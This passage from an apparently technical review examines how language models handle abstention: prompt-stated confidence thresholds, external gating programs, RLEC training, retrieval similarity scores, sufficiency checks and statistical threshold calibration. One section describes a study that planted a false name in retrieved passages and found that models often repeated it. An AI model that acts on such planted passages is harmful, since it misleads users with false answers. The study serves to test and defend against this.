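At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

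Raising the threshold had little effect on abstention, even where there was plenty of room for an increase. The model that abstained on 93% of questions with the line had little room to abstain more, but its abstention did not rise without the line either. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points for them. Wording mattered much more. At the same threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

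Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar sensitivity to wording. They told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70.4% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29.0%, and the small model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

#### The monotonicity test

Average rates can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds. A model that assigns its answer a 70% chance of being correct should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.75 and above. If a model's estimate stays the same across thresholds, it should never abstain at one threshold and answer at a stricter one.

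This condition is a checkable predicate, and a program can apply it without knowing the model's estimate:

```
monotone(decisions):        # one question, thresholds in rising order
    declined = false
    for each decision in decisions:
        if decision is an abstention: declined = true
        else if declined: return FAIL
    return PASS
```

Without the "I abstain" line, the twelve versions failed on 13.5% of questions on average, and one of them failed on 40.1%. These failures are strong evidence of noncompliance, but not proof, because changing the threshold might also change a model's estimate, and some decisions may be partly random.

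A pass is much weaker evidence, because a system that always abstains or always answers is perfectly monotone. With the "I abstain" line, the failure rate fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%, mainly because the models declined nearly everything. This would comply with the rule if they actually gave nearly every answer less than an even chance of being correct, but it was still wasteful. Moon calibrated a gate by adjusting its probabilities to match the observed share of correct answers. By its estimates, 46% of the same questions were worth answering at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct.

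#### Giving the model the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it lacks an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon prompted the model with its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

For example, a model that follows the rule and states a probability of 70% gives its answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withholds it when the threshold is 0.9. At 95%, it answers in both cases. Moon measured how much changing the threshold affected the decisions it should change, and subtracted its effect on the decisions it should not change. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average score was 0.037.

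Two larger models were better at applying a threshold to a number they were given: Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

The evidence on the third requirement, whether models act on a usable estimate, was inconclusive. Moon compared the models' abstentions with those a separate self-assessment would have produced, and the result varied with the model and the grading method.

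#### Larger models

Moon's models were all open, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the questions were short and factual. The results therefore don't show that the strongest current models ignore thresholds. The four frontier models in the *Nature* article generally responded in the right direction.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found a real but inexact response to the threshold. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 1,000 four-option questions with thresholds from 0% to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose but was far too cautious. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. At a threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of questions, according to Moon. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so a compliant model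 would never have abstained at that threshold.

Prompt wording again made a large difference. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

The experiments also showed that confidence influences these decisions. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to Gemma's internal activations moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, with no threshold in the prompt. They do not show that the model can accurately compare this confidence signal with a number in its instructions.

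### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to have the model always answer, and have a program release or withhold the answer based on an estimate of the probability that it is correct. A common estimate, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. The raw number is usually too high, so the operator adjusts it using questions with known answers.

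```
gate(question, threshold):
    answer = model's best answer to question
    p = adjusted probability that answer is correct
    record p, threshold and the decision
    if p > threshold: release answer
    else: abstain
```

Raising the threshold of this kind of gate never increases coverage, because any answer that clears a higher threshold also clears a lower one. Moon compared a gate with the "I abstain" prompt on the same 500 questions. The last two columns give the average score minus that of a system that always abstains. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention t and an error 0.

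| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, gate | Accuracy of answers, prompt | Accuracy of answers, gate | Gain over abstaining, prompt | Gain over abstaining, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

The gate was clearly better at 0.5, mostly because it answered more questions rather than choosing them better. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be conclusive, and at 0.9 both methods did about as well as always abstaining. A perfect gate, which released every correct answer and no wrong one, would have gained 0.237, 0.119 and 0.047 respectively, so most of the possible benefit was still missing.

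These results also overstate the gate's performance, because the labels used to adjust it came from the same set of questions. Half of the questions were from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. When Moon adjusted the gate on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. When Moon adjusted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the gate was too cautious but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. Labels from easier questions thus made the gate overconfident on harder ones, which is more dangerous than being too cautious.

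A good prompt can work better than a gate. Zong and colleagues wrote a prompt that combined a request for the model's confidence, a set of payoffs, and principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. They compared it with a gate that used the model's stated confidence and released the same share of answers. Averaged over three models, the prompt was 28.7% better on a measure that rewards withholding wrong answers and penalises withholding correct ones. For GPT-5 mini, though, the gate was better, with 32.3% of its released answers wrong compared with 35.5% for the prompt.

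The payoffs were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer gains 0.6 and a wrong one loses 1.4, so answering has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of being right is above 1.4/2.0, or 70%. If GPT-5 mini had followed this rule, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. The prompt improved the model's choices about when to answer, but the model still didn't follow the payoffs.

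#### Training a separate selector

P(True) uses the model's existing ability to judge its answers, and training can improve on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* kept the answering model, Qwen3-14B, fixed and trained a second copy, the selector, to recognise when the first model's answers were correct. The selector was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer marked correct or wrong by comparison with the reference answers. Another 500 questions were used to convert the selector's scores into probabilities.

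The scoring rule gave 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − t. The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that was not used in training or adjustment.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
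| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Gate using adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Gate using the trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Averaged across thresholds on TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) gate and made fewer errors among them. At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's answers were more accurate. At the stricter threshold of 0.85, the P(True) gate released only two of 2,000 answers, too few to be useful, while the selector released 20.9% with a selective risk of 11.3%.

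On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. At 0.85, the limit was 15% and 33.8% were wrong. The selector still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than P(True) did, so the problem was largely in converting its scores to probabilities on unfamiliar questions.

Part of the shortfall came from the grading, which counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a reference. After human reviewers corrected some of these labels, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The selector still had no demonstrated gain over abstaining.

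### Training the model to follow the threshold

A gate adds a scoring step for every answer. If a model could be trained to follow a threshold in its prompt, it could decide for itself whether to answer or abstain, and the same model could serve users with different needs.

Early attempts failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half of a group abstains and the other half gives a wrong answer.

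| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| After subtracting the average | +0.5 and −0.5 | +4.5 and −4.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

The penalty for an error should be nine times as large at the stricter threshold, but the final step removes the difference. The same happens in any group with only two distinct rewards. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no signal. Groups that contained all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would have kept some of the difference, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

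Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, a few errors at strict thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty t / (1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best, so the break-even probability remains t. Training begins with b = 0, which keeps the full penalty, and gradually raises b to 1, which limits the penalty to less than 1.

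Changing b gradually was important, because with b fixed at 0 the model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training, and with b fixed at 1 the model did not learn to distinguish the thresholds. The failure with b fixed at 1 may help to explain another result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which also tried to train Qwen3-14B directly. In that study, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about two percentage points, and none of the training changes tested produced a consistent gain. The study left out the division too, but its rewards were the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

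With RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the model's answers from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still below the 90% minimum the user had asked for at the strictest setting.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a model trained to report its confidence, and a program then applied the threshold to the reported confidence. They scored both methods 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, and averaged the scores over values of the threshold t from 0 to 0.9.

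| | Threshold applied by the trained model (RLEC) | Threshold applied by a program to reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.153 | 0.173 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.188 | 0.146 |

Neither approach was better at both sizes. The program had one clear disadvantage because the second model reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 produced the same decisions. RLEC's abstention rate rose steadily when the threshold changed in steps of 0.01.

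Like the gates on PopQA and NQ-Open, RLEC was least reliable where the model had the least knowledge. It remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. The larger model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points, and it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

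Meeting an accuracy target is also weaker than following the threshold on each question. Suppose half of a system's answers have a 99% chance of being right and the other half 60%. Their average accuracy is 79.5%, which meets a target of 75%. But with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, answers in the weaker half lose 0.6 points each on average, and an evaluator who sees only the overall accuracy would not notice the loss.

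Trained abstention can also depend on details of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Training a second version on four thresholds largely corrected this order. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the first version's coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%, and the second version also went back to answering about 93% of questions. Moon's training method was simpler than RLEC, so RLEC may not share this weakness. An operator who relies on trained abstention should still test it with harmless changes to the prompt.

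A gate records the probability and the threshold for every question, so a program can later check whether each decision followed the rule. When the model decides for itself, there is usually no recorded probability to compare with the threshold, so a checker can only look for signs of non-compliance across many answers, such as decisions that fail the monotonicity test. If the rule must hold every time, a program outside the model should therefore apply the threshold. The prompt should also name abstention as a permitted reply, so that the model can decline when it finds no answer. The gate guarantees only that the system applies the threshold to the recorded number. That number may not be the probability that the answer is correct, particularly if it is a retrieval score.

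## Whether a retrieval score measures confidence

A search component usually scores a passage by comparing two lists of numbers. An embedding model converts the question into one list, called a vector, and each passage into another, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

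cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

This example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and the passage's is (4, 3), then q · d is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage with the vector (4, −3) would score 0.

A retrieval score of 0.96 does not mean that the passage or the answer has a 96% chance of being right. Developers typically train embedding models to rank the right passage above wrong ones for the same question, which doesn't make passages that score 0.8 useful 80% of the time. Scales also differ, so 0.6 can be high for one model and low for another. Keyword search systems such as BM25 add up weights for the words that a question and a passage share, and their scores have no upper limit. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) also point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*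 that a search by meaning always returns its best matches, even when the collection doesn't contain the answer.

Many systems nevertheless abstain when the similarity score is low. According to Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, the widely used toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex support this design. It rests on three premises:

- A high score means that the search found a relevant passage.
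- A relevant passage contains enough to answer the question.
- A model that has enough to answer the question answers it correctly.

Small weaknesses in the premises add up, as they do when an answer has to pass several checks at once.

### How AUROC measures a score

Researchers often test such a score with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

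Suppose a search succeeded on three questions, with top scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and failed on two, with top scores of 0.8 and 0.5. The success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means every success scores above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Below 0.5, failures tend to score higher than successes.

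AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it unchanged. It indicates how well a threshold could separate successes from failures, but not where to put the threshold or how likely success is at a given score.

### Whether a high score means a relevant passage

Holdcroft and colleagues ran 11 search systems on 28 datasets and counted a search as successful if at least one of the first 25 documents was relevant. They compared the top score with the score gap, which is the top score minus the 25th. The table gives the range of AUROC across the search systems.

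| Type of question | Top score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning (BEIR, 4 datasets) | 0.583–0.754 | 0.626–0.805 |
| Reasoning about time (TEMPO, 12 datasets) | 0.472–0.649 | 0.526–0.709 |
| Logical reasoning (BRIGHT, 12 datasets) | 0.520–0.611 | 0.605–0.653 |

The top score was a fair signal for some systems when the question and the answer had similar meanings, but it was close to useless on logical questions. A passage can match a question's subject and still fail one of its conditions. For example, "Revenue was $412.0 million in 2024" closely matches a question about revenue in 2025 but gives the figure for the wrong year.

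The score gap helps because a successful search often finds a passage that stands out from the rest, while a failed search returns many that match about equally well. In this invented example, two questions have the same top score, and the gap is the first score minus the fifth.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
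| Question B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The system would answer both questions with a threshold of 0.8 on the top score, but only A with a threshold of 0.1 on the gap. Abstaining on B could be a mistake if its five passages all contained the answer, as might happen when a company repeats its revenue in a press release, a summary and several notes. The gap should therefore be measured to a score ranked below the passages likely to contain the answer. BRIGHT has four or five relevant documents per question, so the 25th score is far enough down the ranking.

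To see how this affects answers, Holdcroft and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.6-27B the first five documents for each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions and told it not to refuse. GPT-4o marked the answers. They then calculated the accuracy of a system that answered only the questions with the highest top scores or the largest gaps. The table shows the results averaged over 14 search systems.

| Share of questions answered | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
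|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chosen by top score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy, chosen by gap | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% | 63.5% |

Choosing which questions to answer by top score barely improved accuracy over answering all of them. With one search system, Qwen2, it lowered accuracy from 65.8% for all questions to 39.1% for the 10% with the highest top scores. Choosing by gap raised that system's accuracy to 76.8%.

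The gap is still only a moderate signal. Its AUROC for predicting whether the final answer was correct averaged 0.573, compared with 0.513 for the top score. BM25's top score also reached 0.573, and with the search system RaDeR, answering the 10% of questions with the highest top scores gave better accuracy than answering the 10% with the largest gaps. On average, neither signal would have achieved 75% accuracy, even if the system had answered only one question in ten.

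A medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar shows the same difficulty. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype that runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from clinical guidelines and gives the best three to a small model. Ren looked for a way to discard poor passages and let the model answer without them. Cosine similarity separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72, but no cutoff worked well. In the table, precision is the share of kept passages that contain complete and specific information, and recall is the share of all such passages that the cutoff keeps.

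| Cosine cutoff | Passages kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 34.5% | 62.7% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41.3% | 23.5% |

About one passage in five was good by this standard. Out of 1,000 passages, a cutoff of 0.50 would keep about 700, but only about 180 of those were good. A cutoff of 0.60 would keep about 110, including about 45 good ones, and discard roughly 150 good ones.

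Ren also tried the top passage's lead over the other retrieved passages, which did worse (AUROC 0.57). This doesn't directly contradict the results for the score gap, because Ren judged individual passages and Holdcroft and colleagues judged whole searches. Still, an operator should test the gap on the system's own questions before relying on it. In an earlier test with a different model, the retrieval score was no better than chance at predicting whether adding the passages would improve the answer (AUROC 0.50).

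### Whether a relevant passage contains enough to answer

Two of Ren's queries show that a passage can be relevant without containing the answer. Both asked how to treat the same pregnant patient, but one described "severe nausea" and the other used the clinical term "hyperemesis gravidarum". The search for "severe nausea" found a section that named suitable drugs. The search for the clinical term found the definition section of the same source, a student exercise and a passage recommending an unnamed antiemetic. All three concerned the right condition, but the resulting answer named no drug.

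Joren, Zhang and colleagues gave this distinction its current name in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They define a context as sufficient for a question if and only if it supports some plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A checker can apply this definition without a reference answer, and a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false.

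The experiments used models that are now old, but they showed that a language model can judge fairly well whether the context is sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They also showed that abstaining whenever the context is insufficient loses correct answers, because the models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses, and some combined partial evidence with what the model already knew. An operator who enforces the sourcing rule loses less by abstaining, since the rule would already reject a figure from memory, which has no document to cite.

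Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. On the questions the model answered, accuracy was 2% to 10% higher than with confidence alone. For the model Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, adding the sufficiency verdict did not improve accuracy.

Sufficiency is a property of all the retrieved passages together. If one report gives the 2024 revenue and another gives the 2025 revenue, calculating growth requires both. A checker that scores each passage separately can therefore fail to detect that one is missing.

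Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, address this with a system that checks a drafted answer against the whole set. First, a small model estimates how likely each passage is to support the answer, refute it or do neither. A simple classifier then combines features such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement among passages into one of three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The system answers only if the verdict is "supported" and the following score clears a threshold:

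score = P(supported) − β × u,

where u measures uncertainty, including disagreement among the passages, and β sets how heavily it counts.

On a benchmark built from questions that need more than one passage, SURE-RAG's average F1 across the three verdicts was 89.5 out of 100. Averaging the estimates for the separate passages gave 65.2, GPT-4o as a judge scored 72.8, and a model trained to read all the passages at once scored 88.9. Ordinary retrieval scores did not improve SURE-RAG's F1, which was 83.7 without any retrieval scores and 83.5 with scores from BM25. Its best result therefore depended on scores that came from the way Qiu and colleagues constructed the benchmark.

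The benefit for abstention was largest when the system answered few questions. The table gives the share of released answers that the passages did not support.

| Coverage | SURE-RAG | Averaging the passages' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.4% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 53.5% |

Some of the increase was unavoidable, because four of the benchmark's five kinds of case had missing or contradictory evidence, so a system that answered most cases was bound to release many unsupported answers. Performance also depended on the type of data. On HaluBench, where answers are longer and more natural, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 33.4, while GPT-4o's was 73.9.

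A gate can also check whether the evidence is sufficient before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a checker that combines three estimates: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. Given a sufficient case and a matching insufficient one, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time. GPT-6 Luna achieved 78.4% when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient.

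Despite this good ranking, RINSE only modestly improved the models' decisions about when to answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered 63.6% of those cases on average. Adding RINSE lowered this to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of cases answered when the documents were sufficient from 86.1% to 78.3%. Since the documents were insufficient in half of the cases, the share of answers given without enough evidence fell only from about 42% to 39%.

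### Whether a model with enough evidence answers correctly

A passage can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) created such passages by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a wrong one. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edit changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". Each altered passage appeared among four others that did not contain an answer. Setiawan also tested the questions with five passages that all lacked an answer. Abstaining was the right response in both conditions.

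Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were instructed to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing from the context, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, and 74.3% for one combination of model and dataset. In 63% of these answers, the model repeated the name planted in the passage.

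Neither a relevance threshold nor a sufficiency check is suited to catching this error. Changing one name hardly changes what a passage is about, so its similarity score should stay high. The altered passage also still supports an answer, so it should pass a sufficiency check. Asking the models to reason step by step about sufficiency lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

Comparing the answer with what the model remembered worked better. The system asked each question again without any passages and abstained if the model confidently gave a different answer. This reduced the share of misleading questions it answered to 13.3%, but also reduced the share of questions it answered from sound passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The method would be of little use for a company's private documents, because the model would have no remembered answer to compare. Setiawan tested only small models, so the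 results do not show how often the strongest current models make this mistake.

Retrieval can also change how readily a model abstains. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when it was given no retrieved passages and on 52% when it was given them. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found the opposite effect with 27 newer models. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on questions that had known answers, so some of the decrease was desirable, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted correct abstentions on questions that the documents could not answer.

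Their benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions are about features that the game's wiki documented only after the searchable collection's cutoff date. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct number is four, but the collection covers only older kinds of armor. Llama 3.3 70B invented an answer of eight. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist, which also counted as an error because the model had no evidence for that claim.

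| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search greatly improved both results. Letting the model search again whenever it judged the passages insufficient added little accuracy and made it more likely to answer questions it should have declined. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the game's Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

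Improving the search had a similar effect. When Thakur and colleagues added a step that rewrote the query and another that reordered the results by relevance, correct abstention fell for all 12 models they tested. This was probably because the improved search returned passages that looked more like an answer but still lacked the necessary fact. Raising a system's relevance scores could therefore make it less reliable when its documents lack the answer.

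Finding the right passage did not ensure a correct answer either. The search included it among the five retrieved passages for 91.0% of the answerable questions, but average accuracy was 68.5%. Abstentions on answerable questions counted as zero, so they contributed to this gap along with wrong answers.

### Which signals a gate can use

The available signals detect different failures and vary widely in cost.

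| Signal | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top retrieval score | Almost none | Near chance on questions that require reasoning |
| Score gap | Almost none | Moderate at best, and small when many passages contain the answer |
| Sufficiency before answering | 36.5 milliseconds per question for RINSE on one GPU | Can pass false evidence |
| Sufficiency of the evidence for a drafted answer | A full answer, plus a check of each claim against each passage | Can pass false evidence |
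| The model's confidence in its answer | A full answer and usually at least one more model call | May reflect memory instead of the documents |

RINSE takes little time compared with writing an answer. The 12 models in the same study took a median of 92 to 855 milliseconds to write even a short answer, so a gate that runs first can save all the time needed to write an answer it blocks. Confidence estimates generally come later. One common method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, which took about half a second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

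Confidence is a poor test of whether the documents support an answer. Chen and colleagues tried four methods that depend on a generated answer, using questions about invented news events that the model could not have known from training. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time. The model was about as confident without the necessary evidence as with it.

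*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a system in which the model answers from memory and again from the retrieved passages. Two small predictors estimate the chance that each answer is correct, and the system can abstain if both estimates are below a threshold. An operator who requires sources could use only the estimate for the answer based on the passages. But SABER needs several samples of the model's reasoning for each answer, labelled examples to train the predictors, and access to the model's internal activations, which commercial services often do not provide.

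A plain score threshold is still defensible for simple lookup, where a good passage closely resembles the question. On BEIR, the top scores from the search systems BGE and SFR had AUROCs of about 0.75. A threshold is also defensible for rejecting questions unrelated to the collection, such as asking an annual-report assistant about the weather. Chen and colleagues found that even counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 on the same scale as AUROC. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same passage.

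The operator should set the threshold using labelled questions about the same collection, and later checks should test the answers that pass the threshold. A threshold set for one embedding model may be far too strict or too loose for another, so the operator needs to set it again when changing the model.

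## Setting the threshold from labelled data

Error costs determine a threshold only when the score is an accurate probability, which a retrieval score is not. For any other score, an operator can decide what share of the released answers may be wrong and use labelled questions to find a threshold that keeps errors below that share. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, let it answer all of them, and have people mark each answer right or wrong. These questions form the calibration set.
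2. Before looking at the marks, choose a risk target, a confidence level and a list of candidate thresholds.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the answers it would release and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the selective risk.
4. Move to the next lower threshold as long as the upper bound meets the target. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

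The upper bound allows for luck in the choice of calibration questions. With e errors in n answers and 90% confidence, the exact binomial bound is the risk r that solves

P(at most e errors in n answers, if the risk is r) = 0.10.

If the true risk were any higher than r, so few errors would occur less than 10% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one annual report are not, because misreading one table can make many of the answers wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) handles a similar problem by keeping questions about related images together, in either the calibration set or the test set.

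Zhang's results also show how much the threshold matters. Zhang aimed to limit the number of correct answers lost to abstention. With the same score, the default threshold lost 298 correct answers and a calibrated threshold lost 8. But the calibrated threshold caught 74.1% of the questions that had no valid answer, while the default caught 92.2%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an operator has labelled 1,000 questions and wants 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the released answers are wrong. Without abstention, 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

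| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 20% | 1.5% | 3.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 350 | 8 | 35% | 2.3% | 3.7% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 480 | 15 | 48% | 3.1% | 4.4% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 580 | 24 | 58% | 4.1% | 5.4% | Fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 660 | 32 | 66% | 4.8% | 6.1% | Not tested |
| 0.70 | 740 | 48 | 74% | 6.5% | 7.8% | Not tested |

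The procedure selects a threshold of 0.85, so the system answers 48% of questions. An operator who looked only at the observed risk would choose 0.75, and the system would answer 66%.

### Why the best-looking threshold is not safe

An observed risk below the target is weak evidence that the true risk is below it. If the true risk at some threshold is 6%, a calibration set with 100 answers above that threshold would still contain five or fewer errors 44% of the time, and would then appear to meet a 5% target.

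An upper bound solves this problem for one threshold chosen in advance, but the problem returns when you search through many thresholds. If six unsafe thresholds each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 47%. Thresholds tested on the same questions are not independent, so the real chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that thresholds tuned on calibration data without an upper bound missed a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, depending on the score.

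The gap can be large when the score is poor. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is among possible answers. They chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target. For the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above strict targets. Phillips and colleagues blame the score, because some models give wrong answers with very low entropy. Part of the gap may come from how they calculated error rates, because they recorded the model's ordinary error rate whenever a threshold released no answers. An upper bound would probably have kept an operator from trusting the threshold, though it would not have improved the score.

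Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance of approving an unsafe one, however many are on the list. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) approves a threshold only if the data reject the hypothesis that its risk is too high. The procedure goes from strict to loose and cannot approve any unsafe threshold without first approving the first unsafe one it meets. The chance of approving that one is at most 10%, so the chance of approving any unsafe threshold is also at most 10%. This holds even if the risk does not fall steadily as the threshold rises.

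The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability among the candidate thresholds. With six candidates, each would have to pass at 98.3% confidence instead of 90%. In the worked example, the upper bound at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to 5.3%, so the operator would have to use 0.90, and coverage would fall from 48% to 35%.

The weakness of the fixed order is that the search ends if the first threshold fails. If the strictest threshold released only 30 answers, all of them correct, the upper bound would be 7.4% and the procedure would stop without approving any threshold. The first threshold therefore has to release enough answers to pass. An operator can estimate how many answers each threshold releases from the scores on a separate, unlabelled batch of questions.

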